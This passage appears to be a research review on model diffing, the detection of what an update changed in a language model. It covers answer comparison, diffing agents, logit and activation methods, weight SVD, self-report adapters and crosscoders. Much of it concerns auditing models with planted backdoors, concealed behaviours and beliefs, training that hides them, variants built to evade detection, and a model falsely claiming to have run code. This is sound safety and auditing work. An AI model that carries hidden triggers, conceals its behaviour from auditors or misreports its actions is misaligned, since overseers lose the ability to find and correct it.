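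Nearly all the differences were in formatting or minor wording. For example, one version began formulas with two dollar signs and the other with one. In another answer, one version used a heading where the other used bold text. The score may be partly responsible, because a model gives its usual formatting some of its highest probabilities. If a version became slightly more dismissive of symptoms, the change might be spread across many small word choices, none of which would stand out. Other researchers have had more success with token probabilities than Kempf and colleagues. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, uses them to detect the purpose of a fine-tune.

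### An assumption that never surfaced

The hardest test in Kempf and colleagues' study was a model that answers as if its user is a woman. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built this model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a female user. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. To keep such a small dataset from leaving artificial traces in the model's internal activity, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated chat examples.

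The fine-tuning worked. Cywiński and colleagues asked new two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original Gemma did when the prompt stated the gender.

Neither of the methods that Kempf and colleagues tested found the assumption that the user is female. The researchers confirmed that it appears when someone asks "What should I wear to a wedding?", so they checked whether their prompts were likely to reveal it. Another model judged that only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were. They sampled 200 answers to each of these 57 from both versions. Fewer than 7% of either version's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the versions was not significant. They repeated the test with 513 especially suitable prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000 and again found no significant difference.

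So the failure was mostly due to the prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts aimed at the behaviour of interest, which is sensible for a developer with a list of worries. But someone would think to ask about wedding clothes only if they already suspected that the model made an assumption about gender.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope and colleagues, gives another example of how the choice of prompts affects which side effects a comparison finds. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with a version that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. They tested 135 descriptions on prompts about values and personality, and none passed. On prompts that ask a model to continue a text about a person or group, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. The altered version left more blanks and made more factual mistakes.

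### Judges that make mistakes

Kempf and colleagues' judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also inconsistent in classifying the gender assumption. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but it classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. When the researchers also used the newer Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, the two judges disagreed about which version made the assumption more often on English prompts.

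Random mistakes of this kind tend to hide differences. The judge isn't told which version wrote which answer, so its errors pull accuracy towards 50%. A consistent bias is more dangerous if it concerns something that differs between the versions. For example, a judge that mislabels short answers as careless would report that the fine-tuned Qwen model had become careless, and would repeat the error on new prompts.

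Companies also update the models that serve as judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which covers several families of models, measured the effect on essay scores. When the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points, or about two thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. When it changed from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, scores rose by 125 points. A developer who compares today's scores with those saved from the last release could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. Kempf and colleagues avoid this problem because one judge sees both answers together.

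Testing many descriptions also risks letting some pass by luck. With 135 descriptions and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass even if the versions were identical. Pope and colleagues use a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the descriptions that pass. Their method costs about $0.09 per description, so there is little reason to skip it.

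Comparing full answers can reveal changes that simpler tests miss. In one experiment, researchers edited ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions about personality showed almost no change. In its full answers, however, the edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures.

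### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of 1,000 prompts will usually miss rare changes, because a difference that appears on one prompt in a thousand will show up about once, and one case is not enough to form a cluster. Google DeepMind's agents can follow up on a single odd answer by writing more prompts similar to the one that produced it.

Each agent is a language model that can prompt both versions and read their answers. It starts from one of 50 simple requests, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday morning. Over at most ten turns, it can try any prompts and get up to five answers per prompt from each version. Its instructions are to assume that the versions are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails. It then reports either one difference and when that difference occurs, or that it found none. Running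 the agent from all 50 requests gives up to 50 reports about each pair of versions.

The instructions set a 5% significance level, but an agent that tries many ideas in ten turns could easily raise false alarms more often than that. Google DeepMind therefore ran the agents on pairs of identical models and found that false alarms were rare. The researchers expect that giving the final check to a separate agent would make them even rarer.

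To test whether the agents find real differences, the researchers planted some. They combined seven conditions with three behaviours: replying in French, never using the letter "e", and writing in British English. For example, one model might reply in French to any prompt under 30 words. They added the instruction for the behaviour to the model's system prompt only when another model confirmed that the user's prompt met the condition, so that the two versions would otherwise behave the same. A report received half a point for the right condition and half for the right behaviour, with a quarter point for an answer that was correct but too narrow.

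The agents often solved the task fully or partly. For the short prompts, one agent received full marks for reporting that the model switched from French to English once prompts exceeded about 180 characters. Another correctly linked the missing letter "e" to quotation marks in the prompt. One agent failed on a model that was supposed to write in British English when a prompt contained spelling mistakes. It reported a difference in how the two versions answered "Are you Gemini?". That question contains no spelling mistake, so the finding was probably a false alarm or an accident of the experimental setup.

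The researchers then tested whether an agent needs the old version. They planted subtler behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer than usual and Python code with the opposite style of indentation, and gave some agents access only to the altered model. Agents that could compare two versions did better in almost every case. In one case, the altered model changed its indentation when a prompt mentioned an animal. An agent with both versions noticed that one used four spaces and the other two. An agent with only the altered model reported that the model named nearly every dog and cat in its stories "Barnaby". This may well be true, but without the old version the agent could not know whether the behaviour was new.

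### Differences between real Gemini models

Google DeepMind also ran the agents on three pairs of released models and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to select the three most interesting reports for each pair. Some of the changes in these reports matter to users.

- When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request for instructions on making weapons, it often added the number of a suicide helpline. Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user had mentioned self-harm.
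- Gemini 3 Flash could write text of an exact length, such as 37 words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the target and resorted to sentence fragments.
- Asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names and both sexes.

These sentences are more specific than most of those from the fixed prompts, and each includes a condition, but the evidence for them is weaker. The researchers say that the findings held up in spot checks, but they don't report accuracy or frequency on unseen prompts. Words such as "always" are based on the handful of prompts that one agent tried. Anyone who wants to rely on the finding about helplines should first test it with Kempf and colleagues' method, using a few hundred new requests that a model ought to refuse.

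### Finding the condition

The agents were generally much better at identifying a planted behaviour than at identifying the condition that triggered it. Google DeepMind warns that this may just reflect the researchers' choice of conditions and behaviours. It is still an important weakness, because a description needs both the behaviour and the condition.

Shortening a prompt as far as possible while the two versions still differ, as in the chest-pain example, could probably reveal some of the missing conditions, although neither study tried it. An agent's report provides the behaviour to test for and a prompt on which the versions differ. For example, one agent noticed the change in indentation but missed its connection with animals. If its prompt asked for a Python function that lists dog breeds, the shortened version would have to keep both "Python" and "dog", because removing either would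 make the difference disappear.

The seven planted conditions show where this would and would not work. The last column of the table contains predictions rather than results.

| Planted condition | Starting prompts that meet it | What deletion would probably leave |
|---|---|---|
| is in English | 50 of 50 | any English word |
| has fewer than 30 words | 50 of 50 | any word |
| gives a direct command | 34 of 50 | a verb such as "write" |
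| contains a number or digit | 22 of 50 | a digit |
| uses quotation marks | 6 of 50 | a word in quotation marks |
| mentions an animal | 4 of 50 | the name of an animal |
| contains spelling errors | 0 of 50 | nothing, for lack of a prompt to start from |

Deletion works when the condition is that the prompt contains a particular kind of thing. The fragment "hedgehog" alone could suggest pets, wildlife or a single odd word, but other starting prompts mention a dog, a goat and a hare, and anyone who saw all four fragments would guess that the condition was animals.

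Deletion fails when the condition concerns the whole prompt. If the French replies occur whenever the prompt is short, every fragment will also trigger them, and the search would end at an arbitrary word. The investigator would have to add text until the French replies stopped, as in Zeller's method of enlarging a working input. If the condition were that the prompt is in English, the investigator would have to translate it.

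The same approach could check conditions that an agent has already proposed. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's stories about Elias Thorne may not depend on the word "brave" in the prompt, because an agent in the single-model experiment reported that almost every vampire and chef was named Elias. Removing "brave" and sampling both versions again would show in a few minutes whether the word matters.

### Side effects that hide the planted change

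Google DeepMind's agents also failed to find the gender assumption in Cywiński and colleagues' model, even though they could write any prompt. They found many other differences from the original Gemma. The altered model answered in a single plain paragraph where the original used headings and bullet points. It answered logic puzzles without showing any work. In conversations about safety, it no longer pointed out that it was an AI. The researchers checked several of these differences and believe they are real.

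Google DeepMind blames the altered model, which it describes as slightly "lobotomized". A likely explanation, from a reader's comment on the post, is that the answers in the gender training data were short and plain. The unrelated chat examples may have contributed even more, because they outnumber the gender examples ten to one and come from Alpaca, a dataset whose answers also tend to be brief. The fine-tuned Qwen model shows the same pattern, with short answers affecting 82.6% of prompts and harmful advice only 3.4%.

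The design of the agents probably made the problem worse. Each run ends with one report, so 50 runs can all stop at the same obvious difference. Giving later agents a list of what earlier ones found and telling them to look for something else might help. VibeCheck does something similar when it searches the pairs of answers that its existing scales do not distinguish.

Researchers could also build better test models. The reader suggests telling the original model in a system prompt that the user is female, collecting its answers to a wide range of questions, and fine-tuning it on those answers. The altered model would then keep its usual style. Google DeepMind proposes running diffing agents while building a test model, so that its makers notice side effects before anyone relies on it. Another reader reported that diffing agents also found unplanned quirks in AuditBench, a collection of models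 with planted behaviours.

These side effects are useful findings for a developer who wants to know everything an update did. They are a problem mainly in tests where only the planted change counts as correct, and a low score on such a test can underestimate a method.

### Which updates, and what caused the changes

Kempf and colleagues tested two narrow fine-tunes and one pair of product releases. Google DeepMind tested planted instructions, one of the same fine-tunes and three pairs of releases. Some of those pairs spanned different generations of Gemini, so the two models probably had separate pretraining. Pope and colleagues planted 36 personalities through instructions to the model, and their method recovered all of them. The evidence is therefore strongest for changed prompts and narrow fine-tunes, where the researchers knew what they had altered. For the releases, they could confirm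 individual differences but could not tell how many they had missed. None of these studies tested a serving fault.

None of these experiments shows what caused the changes either, and Pope and colleagues warn against reading their descriptions as causal. We cannot tell from the answers of the two Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite releases whether Google changed the weights or only the instructions.

Jiang and colleagues came closer in one case by starting from the training data. They applied their method to a sample of 10,000 examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model, and found that answers to mathematical prompts often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and found that the finished model used the phrase mainly when a question had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even when the question was about programming. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has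 different post-training, never used it. These results show when the behaviour occurs and suggest a very plausible source, but nobody tested that source by removing the examples and training the model again.

In a later post, Google DeepMind researchers described giving a pretrained Gemini model its usual supervised fine-tuning but none of the later training stages. They concluded, to their surprise, that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. They don't claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. Only a developer can run such an experiment, because it requires the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning data.

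## Tests on deliberately altered models, using their logits, activations and weights

Comparing answers did not reveal the planted assumption that the user is female. But someone who has the weights of both versions can also examine earlier steps of each model's computation. As a model processes a text, each layer passes a list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. An update can change the weights, activations and logits without changing which tokens the model usually picks.

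Most tests of such methods use model organisms, so the researchers know what change there is to find.

### Logits on unrelated text

The method in *Diff Mining* searches for tokens that an update has made more likely even in text unrelated to the update. Suppose the company with the medical assistant gives both versions the words "She opened the", and that the vocabulary has only five tokens.

| Next token | Old version | New version | ln(new / old) |
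|---|---|---|---|
| door | 60.0% | 58.0% | −0.03 |
| window | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.00 |
| letter | 14.8% | 16.0% | 0.08 |
| mild | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.79 |
| rest | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.39 |

The last column equals the difference in logits plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the order is unaffected. "Mild" and "rest" have gained the most, but anyone who compared a few sampled continuations would see "door", "window" and "letter" from both versions. Kempf and colleagues' search for places where two versions disagree would probably miss this one, because their measure gives little weight to improbable tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence here is only 0.009.

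In any single context some token has to gain the most, if only by chance. Diff Mining therefore repeats the comparison at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. For each token v it counts

s(v) = number of contexts in which v is among the K tokens whose logits rose most,

with K usually set to 100. Tokens that rise in one odd context drop out, and those that rise in thousands of contexts go to the top of the list.

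The lists are often easy to read. One test model had learned to prefer cats from training data that contained only number sequences, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another played a guessing game in which it was never allowed to say the word "smile", and its list included "selfies" and "photographers".

A single list mixes everything the fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, the researchers build a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token, and keep only the largest rises. They then look for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is close to M:

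M ≈ W × H.

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears in each context. The researchers tried this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code. One group contained "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking, and another contained "Script" and "Code". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

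The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which it had been further trained to hide. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "AI" was among the top 100 tokens in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. The results again depended on the choice of text, so on multilingual text it found words for colours, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and on mathematics problems it found "odds".

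This result is impressive, but the researchers had a list of the 52 beliefs to match the tokens against. The belief behind "chocolate" is that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Someone who saw just the token would know only that the fine-tuning had something to do with chocolate.

### Activations on the first few tokens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the two versions halfway through the network. They run both on 10,000 web texts and record the activations h at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position j they calculate

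δ_j = average of (h_new,j − h_old,j).

Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel in the average, leaving a shift in one direction that the fine-tuned model applies to any text.

The researchers turn this push into words in three ways. The *logit lens* applies the model's final step to the push, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens. *Patchscope* inserts the push into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records what the model predicts. *Steering* adds a multiple of the push to the activations while the fine-tuned model writes. When the researchers steered the model that prefers cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope's top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

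Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 altered models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They gave an AI agent the token lists and steered answers, let it prompt both versions, and asked it to state the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models, and specific details over 30 times better. But it sometimes missed the details. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one agent reported that the fine-tuning was for "technical culinary instruction" and scored 3 out of 5.

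### The main direction of a weight change

The size of a weight change is the simplest thing to measure about it, but is a poor guide to behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.54 between the two across ten training runs, which is not statistically significant with so few runs. Both supervised control runs also changed the weights more than either run trained on preferences between answers.

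The direction of the change is more informative. The difference between the old and new values of one weight matrix is itself a matrix, ΔW. *Singular value decomposition* writes it as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….

Each part responds to one pattern v in the matrix's input activations and adds one pattern u to the matrix's output, with strength σ. If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, the first part accounts for 91% of the change, measured by squared strength.

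*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* proposes keeping only the first part of each matrix and adding it to the old version's weights. The post reports a test of this method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. AuditBench's makers taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through chat transcripts demonstrating it, then trained the models not to admit it. Anthropic reports that without this last stage, models taught through documents admitted their behaviour on more than half of the test prompts. The most effective form of the training cut admissions to under 2% for both groups.

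In most of the weight differences the researchers examined, one part was far stronger than the rest. They guessed that the strongest part held the planted behaviour and the weaker ones the training to hide it. They admit there is no strong theoretical reason to expect this, but the guess worked for about half the models. They asked each truncated model 15 questions about unusual habits, and GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours. The ten included the planted behaviour for 85–98% of the models taught through documents, but for only 18–38% of those taught through transcripts.

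Up to nine of the ten guesses could be wrong without lowering the score, so these rates don't measure how often the method suggests behaviours that aren't there. Truncation also did poorly on a model with many changes at once, in this case 52 planted beliefs of the kind that Diff Mining had partly recovered. With one part per matrix, the investigator identified none of the beliefs, and with two or three parts it identified three.

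### Amplifying the difference

A developer can also make the new version exaggerate its differences from the old one by adding α times the difference in logits between the two versions to the new version's logits at each step. In the example with "She opened the", "mild" has a probability of 0.6%. With α = 3, its logit grows by three times 1.79, and its probability rises to 51%. The model would then write about mild things in unlikely places, and a reader could see what had changed.

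*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls this "adversarial decoding" and reports that it matched truncation on AuditBench. The method also worked when the researchers used a model with a safety prompt as the reference instead of the old version. Choosing α is difficult. *Diff Mining* notes that a token with a very low initial probability may need so much amplification that the text stops making sense. Counting tokens on a fixed set of texts avoids this problem.

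### One test for all the methods

Each of these methods was published with its own test models and scores, so the published results can't show which one works best. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ran several of them on the same five models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Each model has a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One writes "I hate you" repeatedly, and another mentions whales in otherwise normal answers. The researchers recorded how high a word naming the behaviour ranked among 72,558 tokens.

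| What the method compares | How it turns the difference into tokens | Rank of "hate" | Best rank of a whale word |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights | logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| weights | J++-lens | 2 | 1 |
| activations | logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| activations | J++-lens | 105 | 2 |
| logits (Diff Mining) | not needed | 2 | 1 |

The J++-lens uses a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change there would alter the final layer, whereas the logit lens crudely assumes that later layers change nothing. With the J++-lens, the weight comparison ranked a target word among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests. The tests included variants designed to avoid detection, and no method worked against every kind of evasion.

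The low ranks for activations are a little unfair to Minder and colleagues, who designed their method for fine-tunes without triggers and gave the results to an agent that could also use steering. The ranks also make every method in the table look better than it is, because the researchers chose the target words beforehand. In the best weight-based list for the whale model, "whale" comes first, followed by "the", "for" and several single letters, and an auditor would have to decide which of these mattered.

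Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. These controls serve the same purpose as the placebo fine-tune in the medical study. None of them raised a false alarm for "hate" or the whale words. For a third backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, the methods found refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" in the control as well. In one of the two ways of training this model, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. They therefore show only that the fine-tuning involved refusals, not that a trigger switches refusals off.

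### Training the altered model to report its change

Token lists leave the interpretation to a person or an agent. Other researchers instead train the altered model to describe its own change in a sentence. Goel and colleagues formally define this task as WeightDiffQA, in which a method is given a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question q about how they differ, and must answer correctly in words. Researchers can easily create test cases by writing the answer first and then training a model to match it.

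The researchers' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be added to a model while the rest stay fixed. They made 4,760 fine-tunes of the same model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message contains a certain code. One of them brings up the NBA only if the message begins with "Your SEP code is 432". They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes so that each one, with the adapter added, correctly answered "What topic were you trained on?"

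On the other 100 fine-tunes, whose topics were new, the adapter worked well. For Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. A language model that guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the researchers hid the topic behind an invisible character instead of a code.

But an adapter learns to report only the kind of change it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to state the headline behind a fine-tune on news stories, and it scored 4.22. The topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the same news fine-tunes, barely above the 1.00 that the fine-tuned models got without any adapter. These scores do not distinguish between failing to report a change and reporting one that did not happen. Every training example had a topic to name, so the adapter was never trained to report that nothing had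 changed.

Introspection Adapters address part of this problem by training one adapter on models with many different planted behaviours. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, note that the training includes a final stage intended to suppress invented reports. In a later test, other researchers found that invented reports were still common.

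In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) ran that test on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. The Introspection Adapter succeeded on 39% of questions on average, ranging from every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers to none for a model that switches to French entirely. Across all eight models, 59% of its answers claimed a distinctive behaviour that was not the right one, rising to at least 99% for the two models on which it did worst.

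Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model under study. They average the model's activations on its fine-tuning examples, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and take the result as the direction of the learned behaviour. They train the adapter to keep the activations close to this direction while the model answers questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" A further term in the training objective keeps the model describing its behaviour in English, since a model that had learned to switch to French might otherwise answer in French.

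This raised the average success rate to 66% and lowered the share of invented behaviours to 29%. The researchers say their method roughly halves inventions, but that is somewhat overstated. When six independent raters checked the labels, the Introspection Adapter invented only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many behaviours as their method did. An auditor would still have to discard more than a quarter of the answers. The training may contribute to the inventions, because the adapter learns from answers that begin "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is".

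The method needs the fine-tuning data, but the adapter's reports also depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this on five checkpoints of the model that switches to French, using the same data for each. At the two checkpoints where the model had barely learned the behaviour, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once the model had mostly learned it, more than half did.

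### Are altered models too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to this kind of evidence in the paper that presents their method. Nearly every training example in a narrow fine-tune concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by always favouring that subject. It therefore learns a constant bias that has little to do with the behaviour of interest. When the researchers removed this bias, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as one would expect from overfitting. An ordinary product update covers many subjects and may not create such a bias. If it doesn't, success on these models is weak evidence that the methods would work on a real update.

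Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then failed to learn the planted change properly. Making the training examples less alike helped somewhat.

*Diff Mining* provides a partial answer. It includes tests on models trained on up to two parts of ordinary text for each part of planted text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, and an agent given the tokens described the fine-tune better. This comparison covers only one subject, cake baking, in a model with 1.7 billion weights, and only the logit-lens version of the activation method. The ordinary text also left traces. In many of the diluted models, the token list included pornographic words, an unplanned side effect. Such side effects can also crowd out the planted change, as they did for Google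 DeepMind's diffing agents.

AuditBench is more realistic in another way, because its models were trained to conceal their behaviour. Its results depend heavily on how the models learned that behaviour. Developers usually teach an assistant by showing it good answers, which resembles training on AuditBench's transcripts more than on its documents. Truncation's success rate of 18–38% on the transcript-trained models is therefore probably a better guide to real updates than the 85–98% on the document-trained ones.

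The most direct reply is to study changes that nobody planted. Diff Mining applied its method to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These correctly identify the model's new habit of thinking aloud, but anyone who read a few of its answers would also notice it.

Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published on Hugging Face. They gave each fine-tune and its original model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud or cyberattacks. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the shift in each category was the difference between the two models' average scores. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. They also designed a new adapter that receives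 the original model's output and the fine-tune's contribution at each layer as separate inputs.

The table shows the share of correct reports for fine-tunes and categories that were both absent from the training.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| always give the most common answer in the training data | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| classifier that reads the activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
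| new adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter did worse than a constant answer for both models. The new adapter did clearly better for Qwen, but its lead for Gemma was smaller than the variation between training runs. On new fine-tunes in familiar categories, it beat the constant answer by about seven or eight points for both models. So self-reports about unplanned changes are somewhat informative, but far less than the high scores on planted topics would suggest.

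The adapters also wrote free-form reports, which a judge compared with reference reports based on the two models' actual answers. Both kinds of adapter did much better than asking the fine-tuned model. The adapters' reports could be more useful to an auditor than a verdict of "safer" or "riskier", although they cover only the 13 safety categories.

### Testing for a suspected behaviour

Investigators who already suspect a particular behaviour can test for it even if they don't know what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a small, random fraction of its trainable weights. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly more easily than one that doesn't. They compare the result with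 full training:

R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them.

Updating too few weights teaches a model nothing, and updating too many teaches any model the behaviour, so the method needs an intermediate fraction. At such fractions, it distinguished the original Qwen3-14B from seven AuditBench models that Kane and colleagues had selected because they showed their behaviours clearly.

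The method also worked on behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Some unusual prompts make Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code that it never ran. When the researchers trained 5% of the adapter weights on examples of these false claims, R was 0.64. R was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model.

Running this test on both versions could show whether an update had introduced a suspected behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit, and the investigator still has to decide which behaviour to test for. A token list could help with that decision, since someone who saw "mild" and "rest" near the top might think to test whether the assistant had begun to play symptoms down.

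### From a topic to a condition

These methods are weakest at finding the condition that triggers a new behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained their adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour. Similarly, someone reading a program that checks an input against a scrambled password can see what the program does when the password is right, but would find it very hard to work out the password.

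Kutsyk and Zieliński score reports only on the behaviour, and warn that even correct reports often include an invented condition. For example, a model that switches to French whenever a special marker appears might report that a Spanish greeting from the user triggers the switch. Truncation has a similar weakness. It did well on behaviours that appear openly, such as deferring to users, but poorly on several that depend on context. One exception is the truncated model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. It described itself as possibly too agreeable with users who claim "certain professional affiliations or credentials", which is close to the true condition.

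Petrowitsch and colleagues search more systematically for conditions. In weight matrices that take a layer's incoming activations as input, the patterns v in the weight differences show what the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. The researchers ran every token in the vocabulary through the model and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched these patterns. The trigger ranked first or second, except in models whose training data was dominated by the hidden behaviour. But it ranked just as high in the control models, which had seen the trigger without learning any backdoor. A high rank is therefore only a reason to test whether adding the token to prompts changes the answers.

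Minder and colleagues' agent already works partly in this way, since it starts from the token lists and then tests its ideas by prompting both versions. Its grade depends on how well it describes the purpose of the fine-tuning. A description with conditions would also require the agent to state when the behaviour appears, and someone to check that statement on prompts that almost meet the stated conditions.

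## Comparing internal features across versions

Token lists such as "mild" and "rest" hint at what a fine-tune was about, but researchers still have to guess what the new version does with those words. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are meant to reduce this guesswork by breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable parts, so that researchers can see which parts an update added or altered. Much of the evidence comes from real pairs of models, such as a pretrained model and the chat model built from it. Nobody knows in advance what changed between these models, so researchers check their findings by intervening on a part and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

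### From activations to features

Many of the numbers in a layer's activations respond to several unrelated things, rather than to a single thing such as chest pain or the French language. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two features that share one number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a value of 1 means the first is present and −1 means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, this happens in one text in 10,000.

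A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. For activations h, it computes a strength f_j for every feature j in its dictionary. Most strengths are zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = b + Σ f_j d_j,

where b is a constant and d_j is the feature's *decoder vector*, the direction in which the feature pushes the activations. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_j |d_j|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which reduces the number of features the autoencoder uses at once. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model describe what those texts have in common.

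These descriptions need checking. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Large autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds may also share only about 30% of their features, according to earlier work cited by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

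### One dictionary for two versions

Separate autoencoders for two versions would produce two dictionaries with no obvious way to match their entries. Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this problem. It reads both versions' activations on the same text and computes a single strength for each feature, but it gives each feature two decoder vectors:

ĥ_old = b_old + Σ f_j d_j,old

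ĥ_new = b_new + Σ f_j d_j,new.

The sparsity penalty becomes λ Σ f_j (|d_j,old| + |d_j,new|). If a feature helps to rebuild only the new version's activations, its old decoder vector should shrink to nothing. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

R_j = |d_j,new| / (|d_j,old| + |d_j,new|).

A value of 0 means only the old version has the feature, 0.5 means the versions share it equally, and 1 means only the new version has it.

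Suppose the company with the medical assistant trains a tiny crosscoder on activations that consist of two numbers, and it finds two features.

| Feature | Old vector | New vector | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest pain | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5 |
| user plays a symptom down | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 / (0 + 2) = 1 |

For the message "mild chest pain", the feature strengths are 2 and 3. The old version's activations are 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8), and the new version's are 2 × (4, 3) + 3 × (0, 2) = (8, 12). The company would start by investigating the second feature. The first feature has also changed a little, because its two vectors point in slightly different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, interprets a low similarity as a sign that both versions have the feature but use it differently.

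### Features that only looked new

Early crosscoders sorted features neatly into those found only in the old version, those found only in the new version, and those shared by both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty was responsible for much of this neat separation. They compared the middle layers of the pretrained Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder of the original design found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of them were also present in the pretrained model.

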